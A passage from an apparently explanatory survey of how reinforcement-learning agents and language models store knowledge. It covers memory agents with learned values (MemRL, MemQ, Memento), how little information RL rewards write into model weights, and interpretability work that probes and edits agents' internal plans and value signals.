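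Each memory consists of an earlier task, a summary of what the agent did, and a Q-value. For every new task, the agent goes through this loop:

1. It finds the memories whose tasks are most similar to the new one and discards any below a similarity threshold.
2. It ranks the rest by (1 − λ) · similarity + λ · Q, with both quantities put on the same scale, and adds the top few to the prompt.
3. The language model attempts the task and receives a reward r.
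4. The agent updates every memory it used by Q ← Q + α(r − Q).
5. The language model summarises the attempt, and the agent stores the summary as a new memory with an initial Q-value.

With λ = 0.5, a memory with a scaled similarity of 1 and a scaled Q-value of −0.8 scores 0.1. A memory with a scaled similarity of 0.2 and a scaled Q-value of 0.8 scores 0.5, so the agent prefers it. If α = 0.3 and a memory's unscaled Q-value is 0.5, a success with reward 1 raises that value to 0.65 and a failure with reward 0 lowers it to 0.35.

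The result is a small table of action values in which each action is the retrieval of a memory. It shares several limits with other tables. Each memory has a single value for all the tasks in which the agent uses it, much as merged table entries share a value. That value is a point estimate with no visit count. With α = 0.3, the value of a memory that helps half the time would keep fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.21. If the agent uses three memories at once, all three receive the same reward, even if only one helped.

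Zhang and colleagues tested MemRL on programming, household tasks in a text-based world, operating-system and database tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Over ten passes through the same tasks, MemRL solved an average of 79.8% of them at least once. MemP, which stores summarised procedures but doesn't learn values for them, solved 76.0%, and ten independent attempts without memory solved 74.3%. On new tasks, with the memory frozen, MemRL averaged 79.4%, compared with 76.6% for MemP and 70.9% without memory.

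The learned values tracked how useful the memories were. The agent succeeded at 21.5% of tasks attempted with the lowest-valued memories and 88.1% of those attempted with the highest-valued ones. But sharing memories between tasks helps only if the tasks have something in common. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the questions differ widely, an agent that used only its earlier attempts at the same question scored 61.0%, about as well as MemRL's 60.6%.

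### MemQ: passing credit to earlier memories

MemRL updates only the memories it has just used. Suppose memory A helped the agent solve a task that produced memory B, and B later helped produce memory C. If C leads to a success, A and B receive no credit. *MemQ* (Liao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by recording each new memory's parents, which are the memories that were in the prompt when the agent created it.

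After a task with reward R, MemQ calculates a prediction error for each memory m it used:

δ = R + γ · Q(new memory) − Q(m)

The error changes Q(m) and the values of m's ancestors, weighted by (γλ)ᵈ for an ancestor d generations back. Here λ controls how fast credit fades, unlike the λ in MemRL's ranking. A new memory starts with the average of its parents' values.

In an example with γ = 0.9, λ = 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, C has a value of 0.5 when it leads to a reward of 1. The new memory also starts at 0.5, so the error is 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.95. The value of C rises by 0.095, that of B by 0.043 and that of A by 0.019. MemQ also limits the size of these changes and averages them if a memory receives several. The parent links record only that a memory was in the prompt, so a useless memory can also receive credit.

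Liao and colleagues tested MemQ on operating-system tasks, programming, function calls, data science and workflow automation. On new tasks it succeeded 56.2% of the time on average, compared with 53.7% for MemP, 53.2% for MemRL and 48.5% without memory. When they stopped credit from reaching earlier generations, success fell by 8.6 percentage points on new programming tasks and by 4 to 5 points on function calls and data science.

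Learned values did not always help in these experiments. MemRL solved 45.7% of new programming problems, while retrieval by similarity alone solved 50.5%. On new data science tasks, MemRL did slightly worse than the model without memory.

On new multiple-choice questions, MemQ scored at most 0.84 points above the best alternative. On graduate-level science questions, it answered 98.5% correctly in its final pass through the questions it had practised on, but only 61.7% of new ones. Without memory, the model scored 52.5% on the practised questions and 47.5% on the new ones. Much of the memory's content therefore helped only with the questions it came from.

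### Memento: values from a table or a small network

*Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives each combination of task and memory its own value, instead of one value per memory. Its agent answers research questions by planning, searching the web and using other tools. Each memory contains a past task, the plan the agent followed and whether it succeeded.

Memento's design includes two ways to estimate how useful a case will be. The table-like version stores a value for each earlier use of the case and averages these values, giving more weight to tasks that resemble the current one. For example, if a case was used twice, with a value of 1 in a task with a similarity weight of 0.8 and a value of 0 in a task with a weight of 0.2, the estimate is 0.8. The parametric version trains a two-layer neural network to predict the probability that a case will lead to success. This training changes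 the small network's weights while the language model's weights stay fixed.

The "non-parametric" version in Zhou and colleagues' experiments retrieves the most similar cases and learns no values, so they did not test the table-like estimate. After five rounds across seven question-answering datasets, accuracy was 85.44% with the small network, 84.85% with similarity alone and 84.47% without any cases. The version without cases had risen from 78.65% in the first round, so stored cases can't explain most of the improvement over time.

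The cases helped more in other tests, raising scores by 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points on three datasets that differed from those used to collect the cases. Memento also solved 87.88% of the validation questions within three attempts and 79.40% of the test questions in GAIA, a benchmark for assistants that use tools. It far outscored systems whose weights had been trained for web research. But those systems used a 7-billion-parameter model, while Memento used GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, so the comparison doesn't show that memory works better than training.

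### How much do the learned values add?

All three papers include a version without memory and one that retrieves by similarity alone, so readers can separate the benefit of having a memory from the benefit of learning values for it. The figures are average success rates or accuracies in percent.

| System and test | No memory | Similarity alone | Learned values |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemRL, new tasks | 70.9 | 76.5 | 79.4 |
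| MemQ, new tasks | 48.5 | 51.4 | 56.2 |
| Memento, fifth round | 84.5 | 84.9 | 85.4 |

In MemRL's test, about two thirds of the gain came from having a memory at all. In the other two tests, the larger share came with the learned values, though Memento's total gain was only one point. The last column probably overstates the effect of the values for MemRL and MemQ, because both also summarise experiences before storing them. They score between 2.5 and 3 points higher on new tasks than MemP, which also summarises experiences.

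### What is lost when the context ends

DQN keeps the situational state (the last few screens) separate from most of the epistemic state (the weights). In a meta-trained network, the activations can record both kinds of state, where the agent is and what it has learned about the current task, while the weights hold what all the training tasks have in common. A language model's context likewise mixes a description of the present task with evidence from earlier attempts.

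Liao and colleagues distinguish the current task, which arrives from outside, from the memory store, which changes with the agent's choices. This resembles the division between situational and epistemic state, but retrieval copies stored knowledge into the prompt, so the same data can belong to both parts, as with the replay buffer.

Storing temporary and lasting information in the same vector of activations can cause a problem when only the temporary part should be reset. On the slippery floor, for example, a new episode should clear the agent's position but keep its knowledge of the floor, and clearing the whole vector removes both. Similarly, a meta-trained predictor that has seen 15 heads in 20 tosses may estimate the probability of heads at 0.73, but after a reset its estimate returns to 0.5, even if the coin is the same. Its weights still hold the method for learning, but it needs new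 tosses to learn about the coin again.

An external memory survives the end of a conversation, and clearing it returns the agent to the results in the "no memory" column of the table. A designer can also delete a single faulty record, which is much harder to do with knowledge stored in the weights. But the agent may already have used that record to create others, which remain after the deletion. MemQ tracks each record's parents, which could help a designer find them.

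## How much does reinforcement learning write into a network?

A language model with 8 billion 16-bit weights takes up 128 billion bits. Reinforcement learning can change every weight, but the reward for a whole answer is often a single 1 or 0. It is therefore unclear how much information this training can add to the network.

### Capacity as a limit on any agent

*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) measures how much an agent retains by the entropy of its agent state, which is roughly the number of bits needed to store that state without loss. The paper distinguishes this information content from physical capacity, the space that the weights and buffers take up. In large networks the information content is usually far smaller, because much of the physical capacity serves to make training easier. For example, a small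 network trained on a large network's outputs typically does much better than the same small network trained on the original labels, so it has room for knowledge that ordinary training doesn't give it.

An agent can therefore predict badly for two reasons, and Kumar and colleagues show that the two errors add up exactly:

prediction error = informational error + inferential error

The informational error is the gap between the best prediction from the full history and the best prediction from the agent state. The inferential error is the gap between the best prediction from the agent state and the one the agent makes.

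Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9 or 0.1, each equally likely at the start, and a long history of tosses has made it practically certain which probability is correct. An agent that didn't store the answer can do no better than predict 0.5, which gives an informational error of 0.53 bits per toss. Storing the answer takes only one bit and removes this error. If the agent has stored that the coin favours heads but predicts 0.7 instead of 0.9, it has an inferential error of 0.17 bits per toss.

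Kumar and colleagues also prove that the agent state can't reduce the error by more bits than it contains. When capacity runs out, the agent has to drop old or ignore new information, even if the environment never changes. In their example, an agent predicts electricity prices in a market with two seasons. If its network is too small to hold both patterns, it does best to relearn each season's pattern when that season returns. An external memory adds capacity, but searching it takes more computation as it grows.

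### Dividing limited capacity

Wen, Precup and colleagues (2025), in *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning*, worked out what an agent should retain if it tracks several changing quantities through noisy measurements. The agent knows how the quantities evolve, but its state may hold at most B bits about past observations on average. For independent quantities, the best rule gives each one

½ · log₂(λ/θ) bits

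where λ is the variance of the best estimate that the full history allows. A quantity with λ below the threshold θ gets nothing, and θ takes the value at which the total is B.

When an agent stores two quantities with variances 16 and 1, it uses its first two bits for the first quantity. This reduces that quantity's squared error due to limited capacity from 16 to 1, which equals the error for the second quantity. The agent then divides any further capacity equally, so with three bits it uses 2.5 for the first and 0.5 for the second. An agent with little capacity should thus leave some things out completely instead of storing everything less precisely.

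This rule assumes that the agent can look back at its whole history when deciding what to retain. Wen and colleagues show that an agent that updates its state step by step can do equally well under certain conditions, which always hold when there is only one quantity to track. They also derive the best way to divide capacity among separate sub-problems in the long run.

### Low-rank adapters and the one-bit argument

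Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) offers a way to test how much capacity reinforcement learning needs in a language model. It trains an existing model further but leaves the original weights as they are. For each weight matrix W, it trains two much smaller matrices, A and B, and the model then uses

W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a fixed scaling factor. Together, A and B form the adapter. Its rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-1 adapter for it has one column and one row, or 8,192 numbers.

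In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reported that, with policy gradient methods, training rank-1 adapters worked as well on mathematics problems as training the full network. In supervised training, where the model imitates example answers, low-rank adapters fell behind full training once the dataset was too large for them.

John Schulman and others at the company had expected this difference. In supervised training, every token of an example answer carries information. In policy-gradient training, the model writes the answers itself, and the only outside information is how each answer scored compared with others to the same problem. This provides on the order of one bit per episode, however long the answer is. With answers of a thousand tokens, supervised training provides about a thousand times as much information per token.

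One of their experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each. At one bit per answer, training supplies about 10,000 × 32 = 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million parameters, nearly ten times the number of bits.

The comparison also depends on how many bits a parameter can hold. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured this by training adapters to memorise random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 incompressible bits. Rank-1 adapters on two small Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, the Llama adapter could hold 6 million bits, about 19 times what the rewards supplied.

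The figure of one bit per answer is an assumption. A reward of 1 or 0 carries a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. It carries 0.47 bits if the model succeeds one time in ten, and none if the model always succeeds or always fails. The total of 320,000 bits is therefore an upper limit for pass-or-fail rewards, though finer-grained rewards could carry more.

The limit is very low on long tasks. A pass-or-fail reward at the end of such a task can give a model less than one bit per million tokens it generates, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. The article includes the caveat that these arguments only set an upper limit on how much a model could learn. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts with the question of why reinforcement learning works so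 well in language models when so little information seems to reach them.

### Learning with 13 parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) shrank the adapter much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method, TinyLoRA, finds the dominant directions of each frozen weight matrix and combines them using fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the strength of each combination, and many weight matrices can share these values. With 13 parameters of 16 bits each, everything the model learns has to fit into 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

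Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, after training with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that compares several answers to the same problem. The size of the improvement is unclear because the paper gives two scores for the untrained model. The text puts it at 76%, which makes the gain 15 percentage points. A table of further results, from training on harder problems, puts the same untrained model at 88.2% and the version with 13 trained parameters at 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points. The table takes its untrained scores from an earlier study, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

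The harder tests in that table leave more room for improvement:

| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

On average, 13 parameters achieved about two thirds of the gain from training the whole model, and 196 achieved 87%.

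Supervised training gained much less from an adapter this small. On GSM8K it reached 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, while reinforcement learning reached 91% and 95%. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model trained to imitate examples can't separate the parts that matter from incidental wording, so it has to store both. In reinforcement learning, the features that matter correlate with reward, and the rest averages out over many samples.

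They also suggest that the model already had the knowledge to solve these problems and that training only had to change its style, for instance by making its solutions longer. Consistent with this explanation, Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to do equally well, and Qwen's original training may have included similar problems. All the tests were in mathematics, so they don't show whether 26 bytes would be enough in a field where the model has less knowledge.

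### How many weights change?

Reinforcement learning seems to leave most weights unchanged even when training isn't restricted to an adapter. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after this stage of training. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, versus 6% to 15% for supervised training. The changed weights were spread over nearly all layers, and the changes had almost full rank, unlike a low-rank adapter's.

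These percentages depend on what counts as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences of up to 0.00001. By this standard, 80.8% of the weights in one model trained with the policy-gradient method PPO were unchanged. With a threshold a thousand times smaller, only 52.5% were unchanged. For a DeepSeek model, the smaller threshold made almost no difference.

The number format also affects how many weights appear to change. The models store their weights in bfloat16, which has two to three significant decimal digits. Next to a weight of 0.02, the nearest values this format can represent are about 0.0001 away, so a much smaller change disappears in rounding. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training in the more precise float32 format. The models performed identically, but no weights stayed unchanged. In their experiments, reinforcement learning had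 therefore made small changes throughout the network, many of which were lost in bfloat16.

Small changes may come from the training data more than from the use of rewards. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised training also left about 90% of the weights unchanged when a model imitated its own correct answers. But direct preference optimisation, which they count as reinforcement learning, changed more than 90% of the weights when the training answers were unlike the model's own.

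The share of changed weights is also a poor measure of information. Even 5% of an 8-billion-parameter model is 400 million weights, but the rewards in the earlier example could supply at most 320,000 bits, so most of that change can't be information from the rewards.

### Does a small update mean a small effect?

Reinforcement learning can change a language model's behaviour a lot even when the rewards contain few bits. If an agent in the corridor stores two complete policies, "always go left" and "always go right", and one bit that selects between them, flipping that bit changes the action in every cell. A pretrained language model stores far more than two ways of answering, and a short instruction can be enough to select a better one.

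Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, looked for this kind of redirection in four pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. They had each base model solve mathematics problems and checked at every position whether the trained version would have chosen a different token. The trained version differed at only 1% to 4% of positions, mostly where the base model was uncertain, and its choice was nearly always among the base model's five most likely tokens.

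Replacing the base model's token with the trained model's choice at these positions raised accuracy to exactly the trained model's level. This had to happen because both models always picked their most likely token, so the corrected answers were the same as the trained model's. The more informative findings are that it took few replacements and that random replacements didn't help.

Akgül and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning selects among abilities the base model already has and doesn't teach new ones. They support this with a method that trains the base model on a few hundred of its own answers, only at uncertain positions and without a reinforcement learning loop. The method matched or exceeded full reinforcement learning on mathematics tests.

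A model can be capable of each step in a solution and still almost never produce the whole solution. Suppose 2% of the tokens in a 1,000-token answer, or 20 tokens, need changing. If the base model chooses each of these correctly with probability 0.3, and all of them matter, it gets the complete sequence right about once in 30 billion attempts. Training that makes the sequence reliable gives the model an ability it lacked for practical purposes, even though each individual change is small.

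Reinforcement learning is much worse than supervised training at adding facts the model wouldn't guess. Tan and colleagues hid secret numbers in the answers to some training examples. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% in eight-digit ones. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, stored none, because the model rarely or never produced a secret by chance and so never earned a reward for it. In a separate test on three-digit addition, supervised training stored about three times as much information specific to its examples as GRPO at the same accuracy.

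The discussion so far covers pretrained models. DQN instead starts from random weights, so everything its network encodes about a game comes from training.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

A language model can lose old abilities when it learns a new task. This forgetting is different from losing plasticity, the ability to learn new things. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues compared how much models forget under reinforcement learning and supervised training. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can, then tested both on unrelated tasks. As the models improved at a new task, their old abilities stayed almost constant with reinforcement learning but declined substantially with supervised training.

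The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from those of the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A detailed test used a small network that classified images of digits as even or odd, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. In this network, the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

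The even-or-odd task also shows why reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the original model. Suppose the network sees an image of a 4 and assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "4", 0.3 to "0" and 0.2 to "7". Both even labels earn a reward. If training removes the wrong answer and rescales the rest, the probabilities become 0.625 for "4" and 0.375 for "0", a KL divergence of 0.32 bits from the original. A supervised dataset might instead label every even image "0". A network trained on it would be just as accurate, but the divergence would be 1.74 bits.

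Shenfeld and colleagues prove that removing wrong answers and rescaling gives the closest distribution that is always correct. They also prove that, under idealised conditions, policy gradient converges to the closest of the optimal policies. Real networks don't satisfy those conditions, so they tested the explanation in two further ways:

- On the science questions, an algorithm that trained only on the model's own correct answers forgot about as little as GRPO. A method that used outside answers, including wrong ones to avoid, behaved like supervised training. What mattered was that the answers came from the model itself.
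- In the digit task, they calculated the correct labels that were closest to the original network's predictions. Supervised training on these labels forgot even less than reinforcement learning.

The second test suggests that rewards do not specially protect old abilities, and that supervised training can preserve them equally well if its examples are close to what the model would already produce.

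### Is distance from the original policy enough?

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, examined the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model after training on science questions. They searched for its circuit, the set of attention heads that produce its answers on the task. An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in the text. The original circuit had 297 heads, 51.6% of the total. The new circuit included about 52% of those heads after supervised training and about 68% after reinforcement learning.

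Some overlap would occur by chance. The circuit after supervised training contained 46% of all heads, so a random selection of that size would include, on average, 46% of the original ones. For the slightly larger circuit after reinforcement learning, the overlap expected by chance is 51%. The supervised model's overlap was only about 6 percentage points above chance, compared with 17 for the reinforcement learning model. The search also ran separately on each model, so some of the apparent loss may come from the search itself.

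The model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its old abilities even though its outputs had a larger KL divergence from the original model's. Rojas Nunez and colleagues take this as a sign that the distance between outputs doesn't fully explain forgetting, and that preserved circuits may help explain why the model kept more of its abilities.

Their experiment tests the rule in *RL's Razor* only indirectly, however, because the rule concerns divergence on the new task and they measured it on the old ones. They also started reinforcement learning from the supervised model instead of the original, so the comparison shows the effect of an additional stage of training. The study gives a reason to doubt that output distance fully explains forgetting, but they analyzed only attention heads in a single model, and the results don't establish that preserving circuits prevents forgetting.

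## What can people read from an agent's internal state?

An entry in a table of action values has a meaning by definition, but a weight in a neural network does not, so people have to experiment to find out what the network stores and whether that information affects its actions.

### Reading and editing tables and posteriors

In the corridor, the entry for stepping right from cell 3 is 0.9, but the table doesn't show why. The entry would also be 0.9 if the step gave a reward of 0.9 immediately and ended the episode. A reader could tell the two cases apart from a stored model, because it records rewards and next cells separately.

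A designer can change a single entry, but the effect on behaviour may be surprising. Suppose stepping right from cell 3 has become dangerous, and the designer sets its entry to −10. An agent that has stopped learning and always takes the highest-valued action now steps left there. In cell 2 it still steps right, because "right" has a value of 0.81 and "left" only 0.656, so it moves back and forth between cells 2 and 3 forever. If the agent is still learning and its rewards don't reflect the danger, later updates gradually undo the edit. With a step size of 0.5, each exploratory step right from cell 3 moves the entry halfway back to its old target.

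A person reading one entry per second would need about 32 years to read a table with a billion entries. A program can search the table for a pattern, such as states where the agent prefers a forbidden action, but someone has to think of the pattern first.

A posterior also shows how much evidence supports an estimate. A reader who knows that each count for the slippery floor started at 1 can tell from the current counts of 2, 3 and 8 that the estimate of 8/13 comes from only ten attempts. A designer can edit these counts too, for instance by adding results from another robot.

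A posterior's spread is a reliable measure of uncertainty only if the agent's assumptions hold. Suppose the floor is dry for 500 attempts and all of them succeed, then wet for another 500 and half of them succeed. An agent that assumes a fixed probability of success ends up with an estimate of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.014. The true probability was never 0.75, and the counts of successes and failures don't show that it changed.

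### Probes

The effect of a single network weight depends on all the others. Inspectors therefore usually study activations, the numbers a network computes for a particular input. They train a probe, a small model that predicts some quantity from the activations. A linear probe that chooses among several classes computes a score for each class k,

scoreₖ = wₖ · g

where g is the list of activations and wₖ is a list of learned weights. It predicts the class with the highest score.

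A powerful probe might compute the answer itself from a copy of the input in the activations. Researchers guard against this by keeping probes small and by training a second probe directly on the input. If the probe on the activations is much more accurate, the network has probably done most of the computation.

### Finding and changing plans in Sokoban

The theorem by Richens and colleagues implies that competent agents contain a model, but it doesn't show where in the network that model is. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

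The agent has no explicit model. Its recurrent network has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the board, and it updates these activations three times before each move. Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning agent would store, for each square, the direction from which it will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each of these has five classes, the four directions and "never", so a linear probe for one of them that uses only the 32 activations at one square has 160 weights.

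The probes, trained on 3,000 episodes and tested on 1,000 others, predicted both facts far better than probes on the board itself. Including the eight neighbouring squares helped only a little, so the network stores most of this information at the matching square. The combined predictions for a whole board look like routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the decoded route first ran through a corridor where the agent couldn't have got behind the box, then changed a few updates later to a longer route that worked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting, the 15 extra updates made the decoded plans better predictions of what it did next.

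To test whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long path to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for one box. Without edits, the agent takes the shorter option. To edit the activations, they added the probe's weights for "never" along the short route and its weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level the long way. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with the weights of untrained random probes. The table gives success rates in percent.

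| Edited layer | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, and their results varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 points for the agent's path. Disturbing the short route is therefore sometimes enough to make the agent take the long one. The box edits in layer 3 give the clearest evidence that the content of the edit matters.

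Editing the agent's plan can also improve its play. In another 200 levels, the agent had to avoid blocking a corridor with the first box. It solved none of them without time to wait, but some edits let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed.

An edit's success also depends on its strength. When Bush and colleagues scaled the added weights down too far, the edits changed little, and when they scaled them up too far, the edits succeeded less often, probably because the activations no longer resembled any that the network normally produces. A failed edit may therefore reflect a badly chosen strength. The probes were also limited to the two facts the researchers had thought to look for, and the evidence on how the agent builds its plans comes mostly from looking at examples.

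### Tracing the planning algorithm

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined another network of the same design and found that they could read its plans without probes by looking at its channels. A channel is one of the 32 activations in a layer, taken across all squares. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high activation at a square means the agent will push a box right from there.

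An inspection of all 96 channels in one agent's network found 59 that hold planned paths, 16 that represent the next action or the positions of objects, and 21 with no identified pattern. Erasing what the 59 path channels carried over from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

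The researchers then traced how the network builds a path through its kernels, small grids of weights that determine how activations at one square affect nearby squares:

1. Some kernels detect boxes and targets and activate path channels next to them.
2. Others extend each path by a square or so at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
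3. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it, so that another path can form.
4. If two directions compete at one square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

This account predicts the effects of changing the network. In one level, the researchers made the negative activations at a wall positive, and the network planned a path through the wall. They also multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4. With this change and a separate probe to choose its moves, the network solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

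The kernels also revealed why the agent usually takes the shorter path, which a table of action values wouldn't. The agent does so because that path is the first to connect a box to a target. Although training penalised every step, the network doesn't give longer paths lower activations.

Taufeeque and colleagues compared their channels with earlier probes by trying to make the agent take a different action in 10,000 situations. Editing the box channels worked in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for a probe. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They attribute the difference to how a probe learns. If one channel causes a move and another merely tends to be active at the same time, both help predict the move, so the probe gives weight to both. An edit based on the probe is then partly applied to a channel that doesn't affect the move.

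The description is still partial, with more than a fifth of the channels unlabelled. The main mechanisms also appeared in four other networks that the researchers trained, but all of these networks have activations laid out like the board. This layout helps people interpret the activations, and language models don't have it.

### Why a network may not use what a probe can decode

Suppose a network for the corridor stores two copies of the cell number, and its later layers use only the first. A probe can read the cell number from either copy, but changing the second doesn't affect the agent's actions. To show that the agent uses the information a probe decodes, an inspector has to edit that information and check that the agent's actions change as predicted more often than they do after random edits of the same size.

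Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, measured reward and decodable state separately. In each task, an agent helps to write a string of symbols, usually 0s and 1s. At each step, the agent chooses the next symbol with probability one half; otherwise the symbol is random. The agent earns a reward of 1 if the finished string meets a hidden rule, such as containing an even number of 1s. It sees every symbol but must track its own progress. Allchin knew the rules, and so could calculate the best achievable success rate and compare the probe's predictions with the true state.

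Low reward had two different causes, which an observer couldn't have distinguished from the rewards alone. When the string had to end in 1000, the probe beat a constant guess by 62 percentage points, yet the agent achieved only 41% of the best possible success rate. When the string had to be a valid barcode number, the agent also did badly, but the probe beat a constant guess by only 3 points. The same type of network learned to track the barcode state perfectly when trained on the correct states, so lack of capacity was not the problem.

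The opposite case, high reward without a decodable state, was rare. Of 153 randomly generated rules, agents failed to represent the state well for 106 and came close to the best possible reward for only two of those.

Allchin also edited the decoded state in agents whose strings had to end in 101. Across five training runs, the agent switched to the predicted action in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits. In two of the runs, the edits worked no better than random ones. Agents trained on the same task can therefore differ in how much an edit to the decoded state affects their actions.

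### Value neurons in language models

A language model trained by policy gradient has no table of values, but its activations may still contain information about how likely it is to succeed. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a probe, a small two-layer network, to predict from one layer's activations whether the model's final answer would be correct. The probe's accuracy hardly fell even when they removed its least important inputs until less than 1% remained. They call the remaining activations value neurons.

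These predictions are modestly accurate before the model starts its answer. Across four models and two sets of questions, the probe had an average probability of 0.67 of ranking a question the model would get right above one it would get wrong, where chance is 0.5. Ranking by question length alone gave 0.62, and on the smallest model it beat the value neurons on both sets. The comparison also favours the value neurons, because Xu and colleagues used the number of inputs that worked best. At the end of an answer, the probe's figure was mostly above 0.8.

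To test whether the model depends on these neurons, they set the top 1% in a single layer to zero. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across the four layers they tested, while zeroing random neurons left accuracy at 74.6%. On other tasks, which they tested in only one layer, accuracy on school-level word problems fell from 93.0% to 52.8%, and results on two tests of factual recall changed by less than 4 points.

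This shows that the neurons matter for reasoning, but not that they matter because they encode value. Xu and colleagues warn that the selected neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. Zeroing such neurons could damage the model regardless of what they encode. The contrast with factual recall could also arise because a mathematics solution takes many steps while a factual answer takes a few words, so the same general damage would have more chances to cause an error in the solution.

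The researchers also looked for neurons that track prediction errors, which they call dopamine neurons by analogy with the brain. After each paragraph of a solution, they had the model finish the solution several times to estimate its chance of success. If that chance rises from 50% to 90% over one paragraph, the prediction error is +0.4 without discounting. Again, a probe could predict these errors from a small fraction of the activations, though the researchers trained and tested it only on changes larger than 0.3.

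A probe of this kind can help a model choose between continuations. Three models solved an average of 72.3% of problems when they wrote four candidates for each paragraph and kept the one with the highest predicted error. They solved 66.1% when the candidate was chosen at random, and 67.3% when it was chosen by asking the model how likely each candidate was to be correct.

### Using decoded values in training

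Information can help a training algorithm even if the model doesn't use it. Policy-gradient methods usually subtract a baseline, the expected reward for a problem, from the reward of each answer to make the updates less noisy. If a model solves a problem 80% of the time, a correct answer counts as +0.2 and a wrong one as −0.8. GRPO estimates the baseline from several answers to the same problem, while PPO trains a second network to estimate it, often as large as the model.

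Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) replaced both with a linear probe in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*. Their method, POISE, predicts the baseline from the model's activations near the end of the problem and near the end of its reasoning, and from its uncertainty about each token. The probe keeps training along with the model because the activations change as the model learns.

The model writes two answers to each problem, and the probe uses the activations from one to set the baseline for the other. Without this exchange, the probe could recognise a correct answer from that answer's own activations and predict a reward of 1. The difference between the reward and the baseline would then be zero, and the model would learn nothing from its success. In a test on mathematics, the average score was 50.1% with the exchange and 40.7% without it. The untrained model scored 25.8%, and PPO with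 a separate value network scored 49.3%.

On 17 benchmarks that included mathematics, programming and science, POISE averaged 58.1 with one model and 49.9 with another. DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, averaged 56.8 and 48.0 with the same amount of compute. The probe's accuracy stayed stable during training. But it gives only one value for a whole answer, so the training algorithm can't use it to identify which step went wrong.

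### The belief–action gap

An agent may choose badly because it has the wrong information about its situation, because it values the wrong outcomes, or because it doesn't act on the information and values it has. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these causes in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a 9 × 9 grid, and it received the grid as text before every move. The researchers recorded 3,194 decisions and compared the model's internal state at the end of its reasoning with its state when it had to choose an action immediately, without reasoning.

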